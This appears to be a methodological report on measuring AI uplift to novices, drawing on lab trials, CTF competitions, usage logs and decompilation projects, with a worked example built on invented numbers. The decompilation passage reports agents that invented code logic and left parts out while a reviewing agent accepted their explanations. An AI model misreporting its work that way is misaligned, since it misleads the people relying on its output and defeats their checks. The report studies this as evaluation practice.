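The best evidence on this comes from a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on a set of biology tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no protocols and no technical guidance from staff. A random half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other half had only the internet.

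The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The models available at the time already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, but that skill did little to help novices finish the laboratory tasks.

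So few novices completed the full sequence that the trial provides little information about the models' relative effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rates with and without models runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut completion by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Both rates were far below the roughly 19% and 40% the researchers had planned for. The trial is much more informative about access. Four of the 77 novices with models completed the sequence, so the true rate for similar novices is unlikely to be above about 13%. Even if the models helped, most novices couldn't complete the full sequence with them in eight weeks.

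The models may have helped people with intermediate steps. In the model group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group reached the step. This resembles RAND's finding that AI mostly helped novices get started. A longer trial might have found a bigger difference, since more people in the model group were partway through when time ran out.

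The participants' records suggest why benchmark skill didn't carry over:

- Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, and was right about as often as the other group.
- Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some laboratory skills are probably easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.
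- About 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, so the models had to rely on a novice's description of what was on the bench.

Using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells, which makes it less likely that novices needed to ask more questions. Hong and colleagues think better prompting skills might still have helped. The laboratory setting also made the task easier than it would be in real life, because participants didn't have to find a workplace or buy equipment.

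A drone project shows the same divide in a different field. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes reporter Matt Smith's attempt to build an autonomous drone with chatbots' help. Smith programmed the drone's onboard computer in a day, but spent months on the hardware and hired several experts. In late July, the drone flew its programmed route by itself, then crashed on its return because its navigation handled latitude and longitude correctly but not altitude.

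The crash shows that software for a physical machine isn't finished just because it runs without an error message. Someone with experience of drones would probably have tested the landing in a simulator or asked what height the drone would return at. Smith's project is only one case, and it's hard to say whether it overstates or understates what novices can do. Smith had help from hired experts, so a novice working alone might have got less far. But Smith used separate parts only because kits were out of stock, and starting from a kit might have been easier.

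A novice's chance of success depends heavily on which parts they can buy ready-made. In Project Fetch the robot dog came fully assembled, so the physical work in the solo test was little more than plugging in a laptop. Researchers can measure how much each half of a job matters by giving some novices working hardware and asking for the software, and giving others working software and asking for the hardware. If nearly everyone in the first group succeeds and hardly anyone in the second does, a cheap hardware kit might make the task accessible to novices, but better coding agents won't.

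### Does access require understanding?

A novice who gets a working result from an agent may have no idea how the result works. Whether that counts as access depends partly on how we define access, but experiments can show how much understanding people lose and where the loss matters.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to do two short tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant scored about 50%, and the other group about 67%. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01).

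All 26 people with the assistant finished both tasks, as did 22 of the 26 without it. On average, the assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. The biggest gap on the quiz was in debugging, where people without it did better. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them.

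How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort 24 of the AI users into six patterns of use. Twelve relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, and their average quiz score works out at about 33%. The other twelve asked conceptual questions or requested explanations, and averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. This doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose their own approach and keener learners may have asked more questions. A follow-up could test this by randomly assigning some people to ask for an explanation of everything the assistant writes.

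These participants were new to the library but not to programming, and most had at least seven years' experience. They used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of knowledge to be greater with agents, since people have even less reason to think about the code.

Balepur and colleagues tested how people continue their work without the agent. After the computer science students had built their web game, they had 20 minutes to add features to it with only the limited chatbot. Students who had used the agent understood their code much less well, and one of them reported not having had to think at all. The agent users still extended their code about as accurately as the other students, because they started from better code. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse.

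These studies measure what participants learned and how much they depend on the tool, so they don't show that participants lacked access to the task. The quiz and the extension test both took the agent away, but someone who needs another feature next week will usually still have it. A traveller with a translation app can order dinner in Japan without speaking Japanese, and a test without the app would not measure that ability.

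Understanding matters more when nobody else will catch a mistake. A traveller shouldn't rely on a translation app to check a contract, because a wrong translation can read as smoothly as a right one. A novice can tell whether an agent has captured the flag in a security challenge or made a robot fetch a ball, but a sales forecast with an error in it may look normal. In work like forecasting, a novice who can't judge the result gets something that resembles the specialist's product and only finds out later whether it was any good.

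A second agent could do the checking. This may well catch many errors, and it's worth allowing in a trial if real users would do it. But two agents can miss the same errors, and a person still has to decide what to do when they disagree. The novice might also have described the wrong goal, and both agents could then approve work that meets it.

Researchers can put whatever the job requires into the pass standard, so they don't need a general rule about how well novices must understand the work. If a specialist would have to answer for the result, researchers can plant an error in the agent's work in a few sessions and pass novices only if they refuse to hand it in. If the result has to last, researchers can bring novices back a month later to make a change, with the agent still available to them.

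## Evidence from usage records, competitions and practice

Researchers set the conditions for trials and solo runs, but ordinary use of coding agents also produces evidence, such as session logs, competition scoreboards, hobby projects and reports of attacks. This evidence covers far more people than any trial and is often only weeks old. However, nobody randomly assigned these people to use a model, so users may have differed from non-users from the start (selection bias).

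For each source, the main question is whether new people are doing the work or the same people are doing more of it.

### Anthropic's coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. An accountant who has never used Python can therefore rate as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce, even though they would count as a novice in a trial of programming.

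Claude also judged whether each user achieved their goal. A "verified success" also required at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
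| Gave up after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to help nearly as much as mastery. The 15% is the rate of verified success in novices' sessions, not the share of novices who can do a task. Even experts reach verified success in only about a third of sessions, and many useful sessions probably end without a test or a saved change.

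The users chose their own tasks, so a marketing analyst may ask for a short script while an engineer asks for a change to a large system. Anthropic partly adjusts for this by comparing sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, broad occupation group and estimated price on a freelance market. But two jobs with the same price can differ in difficulty, and a model estimated the prices. The data also leave out people who couldn't install Claude Code. They include no sessions without Claude, so they can't show uplift for anyone.

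A bigger problem is that the expertise ratings come from the same transcripts as the outcomes. When a session goes badly, Claude has more reason to correct the user, and those corrections may lead it to rate the user lower. Suppose expertise made no difference and 300 of 1,000 sessions succeeded. If Claude rated 10% of the successful users and 25% of the unsuccessful ones as novices, the "novices" would have a success rate of 15% (30 of 205) and everyone else 34% (270 of 795). The difference in ratings alone would therefore produce something close to the real result. The measures also overlap, because asking for tests can make a user look more expert and passing tests count towards verification.

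Expertise probably helps, but how much is uncertain. Anthropic checked its classifiers against a strong reference model whose ratings matched on most sessions, though a second model reading the same transcript could make the same mistake. Rating users' expertise from their first message alone would prevent the session's outcome from influencing the rating. Giving a sample of users a short test would be better still.

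The comparison by occupation avoids some of this circularity. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. The ten largest occupations all had success rates within seven percentage points of the rate for software workers. Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because they are more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied.

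This is encouraging evidence that people can get code written without being professional programmers. It's weaker evidence about people who can't program, because many scientists and analysts write code without having a software job. Claude also had to infer occupations from the transcripts, which it could do in only about 70% of sessions.

The five-point gap stayed the same over the seven months while success rates rose in both groups. Better models may have helped both groups equally. But if less experienced people joined the non-software group as the tool spread, they would have lowered its average and hidden a larger improvement. Following the same accounts over time, and counting new accounts separately, would show which happened.

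### NeuroGrid and the "hindered" rookies

Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and competitions, held a contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025. Teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security chiefs, compares teams that used AI agents with human-only teams, counting only those that attempted at least one challenge. Of the 120 teams with agents, 87 solved at least one, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams.

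The headline result is a solve rate 3.2 times as high for teams with agents as for human-only teams. This figure is the average of the ratios for each challenge, so a challenge that hardly any human-only team solved counts as much as an easy one. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% with agents and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. Much of the larger figure therefore seems to come from human-only teams that solved nothing, some of which may hardly have tried.

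Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, a company article with nearly the same title as the briefing, reports that lower-ranked teams with AI solved more challenges than those without it but were 12.5% slower. This explains why accounts of the contest seem to conflict. The headline of IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) refers to speed, while the briefing's claim that AI helps entry-level staff refers to the number of challenges solved.

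Even the slowdown may not be real. Hack The Box used the median time among teams that solved a challenge, so its figure has the same problem as the speed figures from RAND's trial. Suppose two of ten weak teams can solve a challenge unaided, in one hour and two hours, for a median of 1.5 hours. With AI, those two take just as long, but three more teams solve it in four, five and six hours. The median rises to four hours, although no team got slower. Hack The Box attributes the slowdown to teams getting stuck in unproductive loops. Those loops may be part of the explanation, but we can't tell from the median alone whether AI slowed a team down or enabled it to solve a challenge it would otherwise have failed.

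The briefing's "early career" figures also cover all teams, not just beginners. It defines the higher tiers by final ranking, with "elite" meaning the top 5%, so three experts who dropped out after an hour would rank low, and a beginner with an excellent agent might rank high. If the company ranked the two groups separately, the elite AI tier contained only six teams. Ranking teams by their results in earlier competitions would have measured skill much better.

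Human and AI teams also entered separate contests, and the AI contest attracted people who build agents. In *Neurogrid CTF*, one of them, 0ca (2025), describes adapting a home-made agent to the event and then mostly supervising it, restarting tools and encouraging it when it gave up. That entry came fifth, with 38 of 45 flags. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the winner was a purpose-built security agent that solved 15 challenges in its first hour. The best human team beat the best AI team by 36 challenges to 32. Comparing such AI entrants with an open field of human teams gives better evidence of what good agents can do than of what a novice could do with one.

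A later competition for companies' security teams gives a better idea of who uses agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had registered agent accounts, which is 68% of the top 25 and 21% of the next 75. The brief notes that this doesn't prove agents caused the higher scores, since strong teams may have adopted them first. The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from three in 2025 to 15 in 2026, but the challenges, competitors and tools also changed. Overall, the results seem to reflect gains by established teams more than newcomers catching up.

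Competitions may become less useful as evidence because it's getting harder to know which results are unaided. UMassCTF created an "Old Fashioned" division in 2026 after agents began solving easy and medium challenges in capture-the-flag contests. A division without agents could provide an unaided baseline, although people who choose it may differ from those who don't.

### Inexperienced people who did well

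Tang and colleagues studied a university competition that was smaller than NeuroGrid, but they recorded much more about each person. Before the competition, the 41 participants reported their knowledge of security and their experience with AI. People with more AI experience used deliberate prompting techniques more often (66% against 23%) and succeeded at more of the tasks they brought to the assistant (62% against 27%). The strongest players also told the assistant what they had noticed and which approaches seemed promising.

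Among people with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores and 91% solved several challenges. Among people with little experience of either, 85% solved one challenge or none. These groups are small, and the 64% and 91% would match seven and ten people out of 11.

The study measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had previously solved with AI, and counted more than five as "high". People in the high group had therefore practised the task itself, whatever they thought of their own security knowledge. They may have been more skilled at security than the others rather than better at prompting, so the results don't establish that skill with AI can replace knowledge of security. Everyone also had access to the assistant, so there was no unaided group for measuring how much it helped.

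User 21 is a more convincing case. They reported no experience in any area of security, and their messages mostly supported that. They kept asking the assistant to explain things, used the answers to set it new tasks, and came second among the participants with no experience. They said afterwards that not knowing what to ask had limited them most, and that they couldn't have solved several of the challenges without the assistant. That last claim is a guess, but it's worth testing in a trial.

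The case study *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* followed one student for almost a year. After practising on five beginner challenges, the student used an agent on five challenges from an Austrian national competition and solved four.

| Challenge | Student with agent | Average among surveyed solvers |
|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | 7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | 1 hour | 0.8 hours |
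| Nokia (easy) | 1 hour | 2.3 hours |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | Not solved in 10 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | 4 hours | 7.7 hours |

The comparison times come from an online survey of 29 people who had tried the competition. They volunteered and reported their own times, and many of them used AI. Only four people answered the questions about each of the two hardest challenges. The student also co-wrote the study with one other person and never tried comparable challenges without the agent. The study therefore shows that an IT worker new to security could reach this level with an agent, but it doesn't separate the effect of the agent from that of a year of practice.

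### Who is rebuilding old games?

Game decompilation would be a striking example of access if newcomers were doing it. The main evidence of this comes from Encounter, the pseudonymous administrator of the hobbyist site decomp.dev. In a closing statement reported by Koebler, Encounter wrote that "anyone with an AI subscription" can make a basic working port. Encounter also complained that opportunists take volunteers' unfinished code and rush out barely functional versions. *Video Game Decomp Hub Closes Due To AI* (Kotzer, 2026) reports complaints about "drive-by contributions", which also suggests that people from outside the community were contributing.

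But much of the progress has other causes. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) points out that many of the recent successes build on five or six years of volunteers' work, with AI largely completing the final part. Better tools also helped. Decompilation suits agents because they can compile their code and check whether it matches the original program byte for byte, without needing a person to judge it.

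In some projects, the people already involved are clearly doing more. In December 2025, the software blogger Willison described a hobbyist who was already rebuilding a snowboarding game and sped up greatly after switching to a newer model and Claude Code. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes what is probably the largest example. Heumann and other members of the community spent three months directing agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware identifies it as the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 in *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

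Heumann's account also shows how a novice could easily stop too early and publish code without knowing that anything was wrong with it. After a month, the agents had worked through about 80% of the game. It started, showed its menu and loaded maps, so the team thought the code was good, but the agents had invented some of the logic and left other parts out, and a reviewing agent had accepted their explanations. The team realised it needed an automatic check of each function against the original. Tom's Hardware reports that 83% of the functions now match exactly.

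Whether decompilation has become accessible to non-experts therefore depends on what counts as success. Newcomers are probably making ports that run, but accurate reconstructions still seem to come mostly from people who know how to check them. Nobody has counted how many come from each group.

Project histories would make such a count possible. Total output is the number of contributors multiplied by the average output of each, so the same sixfold rise can have very different causes, as these invented figures show:

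| | Contributors | Functions each per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Veterans speed up | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Newcomers arrive | 600 | 10 | 6,000 |

Researchers could sort contributors by the date of their first decompilation work and see how much of the rise comes from people who started after a capable model appeared. Some of these people will be professional programmers, and some will be veterans with new accounts, so it's worth contacting a sample. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) explains that the site still tracks existing projects but no longer accepts new ones. A study that relied on it would miss newer projects, which are the most likely to involve newcomers.

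Even a careful count of newcomers who succeed would leave out those who tried and gave up. If 500 newcomers finish a port, the success rate is 50% if 1,000 tried and 1% if 50,000 did.

### Reports of attacks

Suppose a government security agency reports that attacks by people using AI have risen sharply, and that these attacks are faster and cheaper than before but use no new techniques.

Experienced attackers who use AI to work faster would produce this pattern, and so would novices whose agents repeat well-known methods. The lack of new techniques is therefore weak evidence of who is responsible. Lower costs could attract beginners and also let existing groups attack more often. The number of reports may also rise because defenders are looking harder for signs of AI, while skilled attackers who use it quietly may never appear in the figures.

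Information about the attackers would be much more useful than a larger count of attacks, because it is directly relevant to whether non-experts can carry them out. Investigators could check whether the number of separate groups is growing, and whether the people they identify have technical training or earlier offences. This evidence arrives late and over-represents people who get caught, who may be less skilled than average.

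### Combining records with trials

Records can reveal changes quickly and show whether many people are doing a task, which a trial can't. A trial can show whether the model is the reason they succeed. A reasonable procedure for using both is:

1. Define the novices, the task and the pass standard, and set the success rate that would count as access.
2. Before looking at the records, write down what they should show if novices can now do the task, and what they should show if only experts have sped up.
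3. Count successes by newcomers separately from successes by people with a track record, and look for failed attempts too.
4. Compare the change with a similar activity in which agents are little help, in case interest in the whole field is growing.
5. Run a trial with current agents, including an unaided group.
6. Give a random sample of successful newcomers the trial's screening test, then watch them do a similar task.

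Step 2 helps avoid giving too much weight to a dramatic but uninformative result. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it's false. Suppose a surge in total output has a 90% chance of appearing if novices can do the task and an 80% chance if only veterans have sped up. Someone who was 50% confident that novices can do the task should be only 53% confident after seeing the surge. Now suppose most of the sampled newcomers turn out to be real novices and pass while researchers watch. If that result has a 60% chance when novices can do the task and a 5% chance when only veterans have sped up, it would raise confidence from 50% to 92%.

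The trial can then confirm or refute access at the chosen threshold. If the threshold is a 50% success rate and 30 novices take part with the agent, 20 or more passes would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 50%. Ten or fewer would show with the same confidence that it is below 50%, and anything in between would be inconclusive. Confirming access also requires that unaided novices rarely pass.

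| Novices in the trial | Newcomers in the records | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass with the agent, rarely without | Many succeed | The task has become accessible |
| Pass with the agent, rarely without | Few succeed | Novices can do it, but cost, lack of interest or harder real conditions hold them back |
| Fail with the agent | Many succeed | The trial is out of date, or the newcomers have other relevant skills |
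| Fail with the agent | Few succeed, while veterans do more | It is still specialist work |

A record of many newcomers trying and failing with current agents would be much stronger evidence against access than a lack of newcomers, which doesn't refute it by itself. If the trial and the records disagree, watching the successful newcomers is usually the quickest way to find out why. If some of them complete the task despite failing the screening test for specialist knowledge, the trial missed something, perhaps a newer agent or a longer time limit. If most of the successful newcomers are experienced programmers, the trial's result may still hold for novices, and the records are evidence of access only for programmers.

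## A complete assessment with invented numbers

A laboratory owns a carbon dioxide sensor whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The laboratory has no manual or software for the sensor, so someone has to work out how it communicates and write a program to control it. Researchers want to know whether coding agents have made this job accessible to laboratory staff who can't program. The task is harmless, and all the data in this example are invented.

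Real laboratories have similar problems. *LAP* (2026), a proposed standard for connecting AI agents to instruments, points out that each new laboratory, and often each new instrument, still needs its own connecting software. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT write control scripts for an electrical measuring device and a motorised stage. They suggest this could help people with limited programming experience. But they had the manufacturers' documentation and planned the hardware themselves, so their success is little evidence of how a novice would do with an undocumented sensor.

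### Fixing the standard first

The researchers build copies of the sensor that use a new command language, so nobody can find a solution online. The novices are technicians who can't program and fail a short test on how instruments communicate. The experts are engineers who write instrument software for a living.

Each participant has one eight-hour day. Participants in the groups with a model can also spend up to $50 on using it. To pass, a participant must submit a program that takes 60 readings in a row within 2% of a reference instrument. The program must do this in all three test runs on a second copy of the sensor, and a computer checks the readings.

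The task counts as accessible if novices with the model reach at least 80% of the unaided experts' success rate. The laboratory can accept a rate below the experts' because after a failed attempt it has lost a day and can still call an engineer. The plan also requires that fewer than 20% of unaided novices pass, since otherwise the task was never really out of their reach.

Medical researchers use a similar rule to test whether a new drug is nearly as good as the standard one. They call the largest shortfall they would accept the margin. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* recommends justifying the margin in advance and keeping it smaller than a cautious estimate of the standard drug's advantage over a placebo. Here the experts correspond to the standard drug and the unaided novices to the placebo. If 80% of experts pass, the margin is 16 percentage points. If experts were only 15 points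 ahead of unaided novices, the novices would meet the access threshold without any model.

The researchers will calculate N₁ − 0.8 × E₀, the novices' success rate with the model minus 80% of the unaided experts' rate. If the whole 95% interval for this difference is above zero, the task is accessible. If the whole interval is below zero, the task isn't accessible. If the interval includes zero, the question is undecided. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* describes the same principle for drugs, where the entire interval has to be on the right side of the margin.

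### Solo runs with three generations of models

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers test three model generations at the lowest hint level, using a goal written by a technician. They have agreed to hold a trial if at least 10 of 20 runs succeed.

| Model | Successful runs | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| Second generation | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
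| Third generation | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work well for small samples of passes and failures. The more common normal approximation would give the first model an interval of 0% to 0%, but 20 failures don't prove that it can never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on samples of 15 pass-or-fail results. The Wilson method's 95% intervals contained the true rate about 96% of the time, compared with only 72% for the standard t method.

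The rise from zero to three successes could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The rise from three to 13 almost certainly isn't (p = 0.003), and it takes the model past the agreed threshold for a trial.

The third model's result makes a trial worthwhile because an agent that succeeds 65% of the time could plausibly bring novices close to the access threshold. But a researcher had installed the agent and connected the sensor, so the runs don't measure how many novices would complete those steps themselves.

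The threshold of ten successes suits a laboratory deciding whom to hire, but it could be too high for a dangerous task, because five independent attempts with the second model would give a 56% chance of at least one success.

### The trial's results

The researchers randomly assign 80 novices and 80 experts to work with or without the third model, with 40 people in each of the four groups. That is more than enough to detect a large uplift among novices.

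| Group | Passed | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices alone | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1% to 17% |
| Novices with the model | 22 of 40 | 55% | 40% to 69% |
| Experts alone | 32 of 40 | 80% | 65% to 90% |
| Experts with the model | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77% to 96% |

Very few unaided novices pass, and the top of their interval is below the 20% limit. The task therefore did need a specialist.

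For novice uplift, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 40 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40), or 8.6 percentage points. The 95% interval is the 50-point uplift plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The same method gives a standard error of 7.9 points for expert uplift. The standard error of the difference between the two uplifts is √(8.6² + 7.9²), or 11.7 points.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
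|---|---|---|---|
| Novice uplift | 55 − 5 | 50 points | 33 to 67 |
| Expert uplift | 90 − 80 | 10 points | about −6 to 26 |
| Difference in uplift | 50 − 10 | 40 points | 17 to 63 |
| Skill gap closed | 50 ÷ 75 | 67% | roughly 44% to 92% |

The first three intervals use the normal approximation, which is a little rough when one group has only two successes. A method based on Wilson intervals gives 31 to 65 points for novice uplift and hardly changes the interval for experts. The choice doesn't affect the conclusions here, but the researchers should name the method in their plan so that they can't pick the more flattering interval later.

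The novices' uplift is well established. The experts' uplift isn't, because its interval includes zero, though the model may still have saved them time.

The model also raised novices' success rate by more percentage points than experts' (p = 0.0006), partly because experts had less room to improve. Novices gained more in odds too. The model multiplied their odds of success by about 23, compared with 2.25 for experts. But the evidence for a difference is weaker on that scale (p = 0.02), so the researchers should state their claim in percentage points.

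### Uplift is established, but access is undecided

Since 80% of unaided experts passed, novices needed to reach 64%. They reached 55%, but the interval for that rate runs from 40% to 69%, so their true rate could be above 64%.

The 64% is also an estimate, because it depends on the results of 40 experts. Allowing for both sources of error, the standard error of the shortfall is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40 + 0.8² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40), or 9.4 points. The 95% interval for N₁ − 0.8 × E₀ runs from −27 to +9 points. Under the researchers' preset rule, access is undecided. If novices were exactly at the threshold, a trial of this size would show them at least nine points short about 17% of the time.

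The result also depends on how hard the experts tried. If poor pay or a rushed schedule had cut their success rate to 65%, the threshold would have fallen to 52%, and the novices' success rate would have been above it. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviews 115 human baselines with a checklist and argues that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough for reliable comparisons with AI. An access threshold based on experts' performance has the same weakness.

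The agent succeeded in 65% of its solo runs. If the runs were independent, a novice who could recognise a bad program and start again up to twice would pass about 96% of the time, but only 55% of the novices passed. Suppose the laboratory finds in its logs that 11 of the 18 who failed had handed in a program that gave steady, believable but wrong readings. It could then try giving novices a cheap reference meter, which might help them more than a better model would.

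*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single go/no-go answer from uplift studies. The laboratory in this example does need one, because it has to decide whether to call an engineer. But a verdict of "undecided" is much more useful with an explanation of the 11 failures.

### What study would decide it

A follow-up needs only two of the four groups, novices with the model and unaided experts. If the true rates are 55% and 80%, it would need about 340 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that novices fall short. That is 680 people, more than four times as many as in the first trial, because the follow-up must detect a gap of nine points instead of 50.

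The laboratory could reduce the study's cost by replacing the threshold with a fixed success rate of 64%. The study would then need no experts and only about 230 novices. This changes the question slightly, from whether novices are nearly as good as experts to whether they succeed often enough for the laboratory's purposes. The laboratory's manager may be interested in the second question rather than the first.

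It could instead wait for the next model. If that model raised novices' success rate to 80% and the experts' rate stayed the same, about 80 people per group would be enough to show access. Unless a decision depends on the present model, it makes sense to repeat the 20 solo runs with each new release and run the follow-up once nearly all 20 succeed.

The follow-up should use new participants and have its own verdict. If the researchers added people to the first trial until the interval excluded zero, they would be more likely to reach a false conclusion. They also shouldn't assume that the follow-up will find as large an uplift as the first trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, the effects are typically less than half as large as the originals.

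### How one expert's hint changes the verdict

Now suppose the researchers discover from their records that the instructions for the last 20 novices with the model mistakenly included a hint. It said that the sensor ignores all commands until it receives a wake-up message, which only someone who had already studied the sensor could have known. Seven of the first 20 novices passed without the hint, and 15 of the last 20 passed with it.

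| Novices with the model | Passed | Success rate | Rate minus the 64% threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 7 of 20 | 35% | −29 points (−52 to −6) |
| With the hint | 15 of 20 | 75% | +11 points (−10 to +32) |
| Both together | 22 of 40 | 55% | −9 points (−27 to +9) |

The total is still 22 successes, but the verdict for novices working without an expert changes from undecided to not accessible. There is still uplift, since 35% is 30 points above the rate for unaided novices (8 to 52). Whether the task is accessible to novices with an expert's hint remains undecided.

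This new verdict is reasonable only if participants came in random order. If the most eager technicians signed up first, for example, the first 20 might not represent the rest. The researchers also have to report that they split the group after seeing the results. If all 40 novices had received the hint, the researchers couldn't have separated its effect from the model's, and the trial would have given no direct evidence about novices working without an expert.

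Although the hint is only one sentence, the engineer may need most of a day with the sensor to work out what to write. The hint therefore saves money only if the laboratory has many sensors of the same kind.

### What each kind of evidence can support

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* separates several questions that are easy to confuse when looking at a single result, including whether the test measures the right skill, whether the model caused the difference, how precise the estimate is, and whether the finding applies elsewhere. A good answer to one doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. The sensor trial gives strong evidence that the model caused the difference, but it used only one sensor design. Adding participants would make the 55% estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether novices could manage a different sensor. Spreading the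 same 160 people over ten designs would give much better evidence of that.

The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence could support about the sensor task, assuming that nobody supplied the extra hint.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports | A sentence that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One success story | A technician got the sensor working with an agent. | Technicians can now do this. |
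| A benchmark score | This model solves more instrument-programming problems than the last one. | People using it will program instruments better. |
| Solo runs with only the goal | Once set up, this agent completes the task in roughly 43% to 82% of runs. | A novice with this agent would do equally well. |
| Solo runs with an expert's hint | The agent can complete the task once an expert has supplied this information. | The agent no longer needs an expert. |
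| Solo runs over several generations | The third model succeeds more often than the second on the same test. | The next model will succeed every time. |
| A trial with novices | Access to this model raised the success rate of novices like these by about 50 points. | The task is now accessible. |
| A trial with novices and experts | The model raised novices' success rate by more percentage points than experts'. | Experts gain nothing from the model. |
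| A trial with an access threshold set in advance | Novices like these reach the threshold, fall short of it, or may do either. | Anyone can do it, or no novice can. |
| Records of ordinary use | More newcomers are completing this kind of work than before. | The model is the reason. |

### What a report must state

Readers can check these claims only if the researchers publish enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 criteria for what AI developers should disclose about tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The score measures only openness, so a badly designed test could get full marks if its developer described it honestly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025, partly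 to find out which criteria are hard to meet.

The standard's first version is for benchmarks and offers only preliminary advice on trials with people. Adapted to the sensor study, a short list would be:

- **Purpose:** the decision that the study should inform, and the people and setting it is about. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry, also puts this first.
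- **Task and standard:** an example of the task, the pass standard, the access threshold and the date when the researchers fixed them.
- **People:** how the researchers recruited and screened novices and experts, what they paid them, how much time they allowed and how many dropped out.
- **Model:** the exact version, the agent software, any active safeguards, the spending limit and the wording of every prompt and hint.
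- **Control group:** what its members could use, and how the researchers checked that they didn't use a model.
- **Results:** the number of attempts and successes in every group, with intervals and the method behind them. For solo runs, this includes the average as well as the best result.
- **Conclusion:** the verdict, the results that would have changed it, and any serious disagreement within the team.
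- **Outlook:** how performance might change over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use the model.
- **Interests:** who paid for the study, and whether the model's developer provided money or free access.

A study of a dangerous task may have to leave some of this out. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that the public report include a statement from that body. The sensor study contains no sensitive details, so its researchers can publish everything except the sensor's command language, which they need to keep private for the next round.
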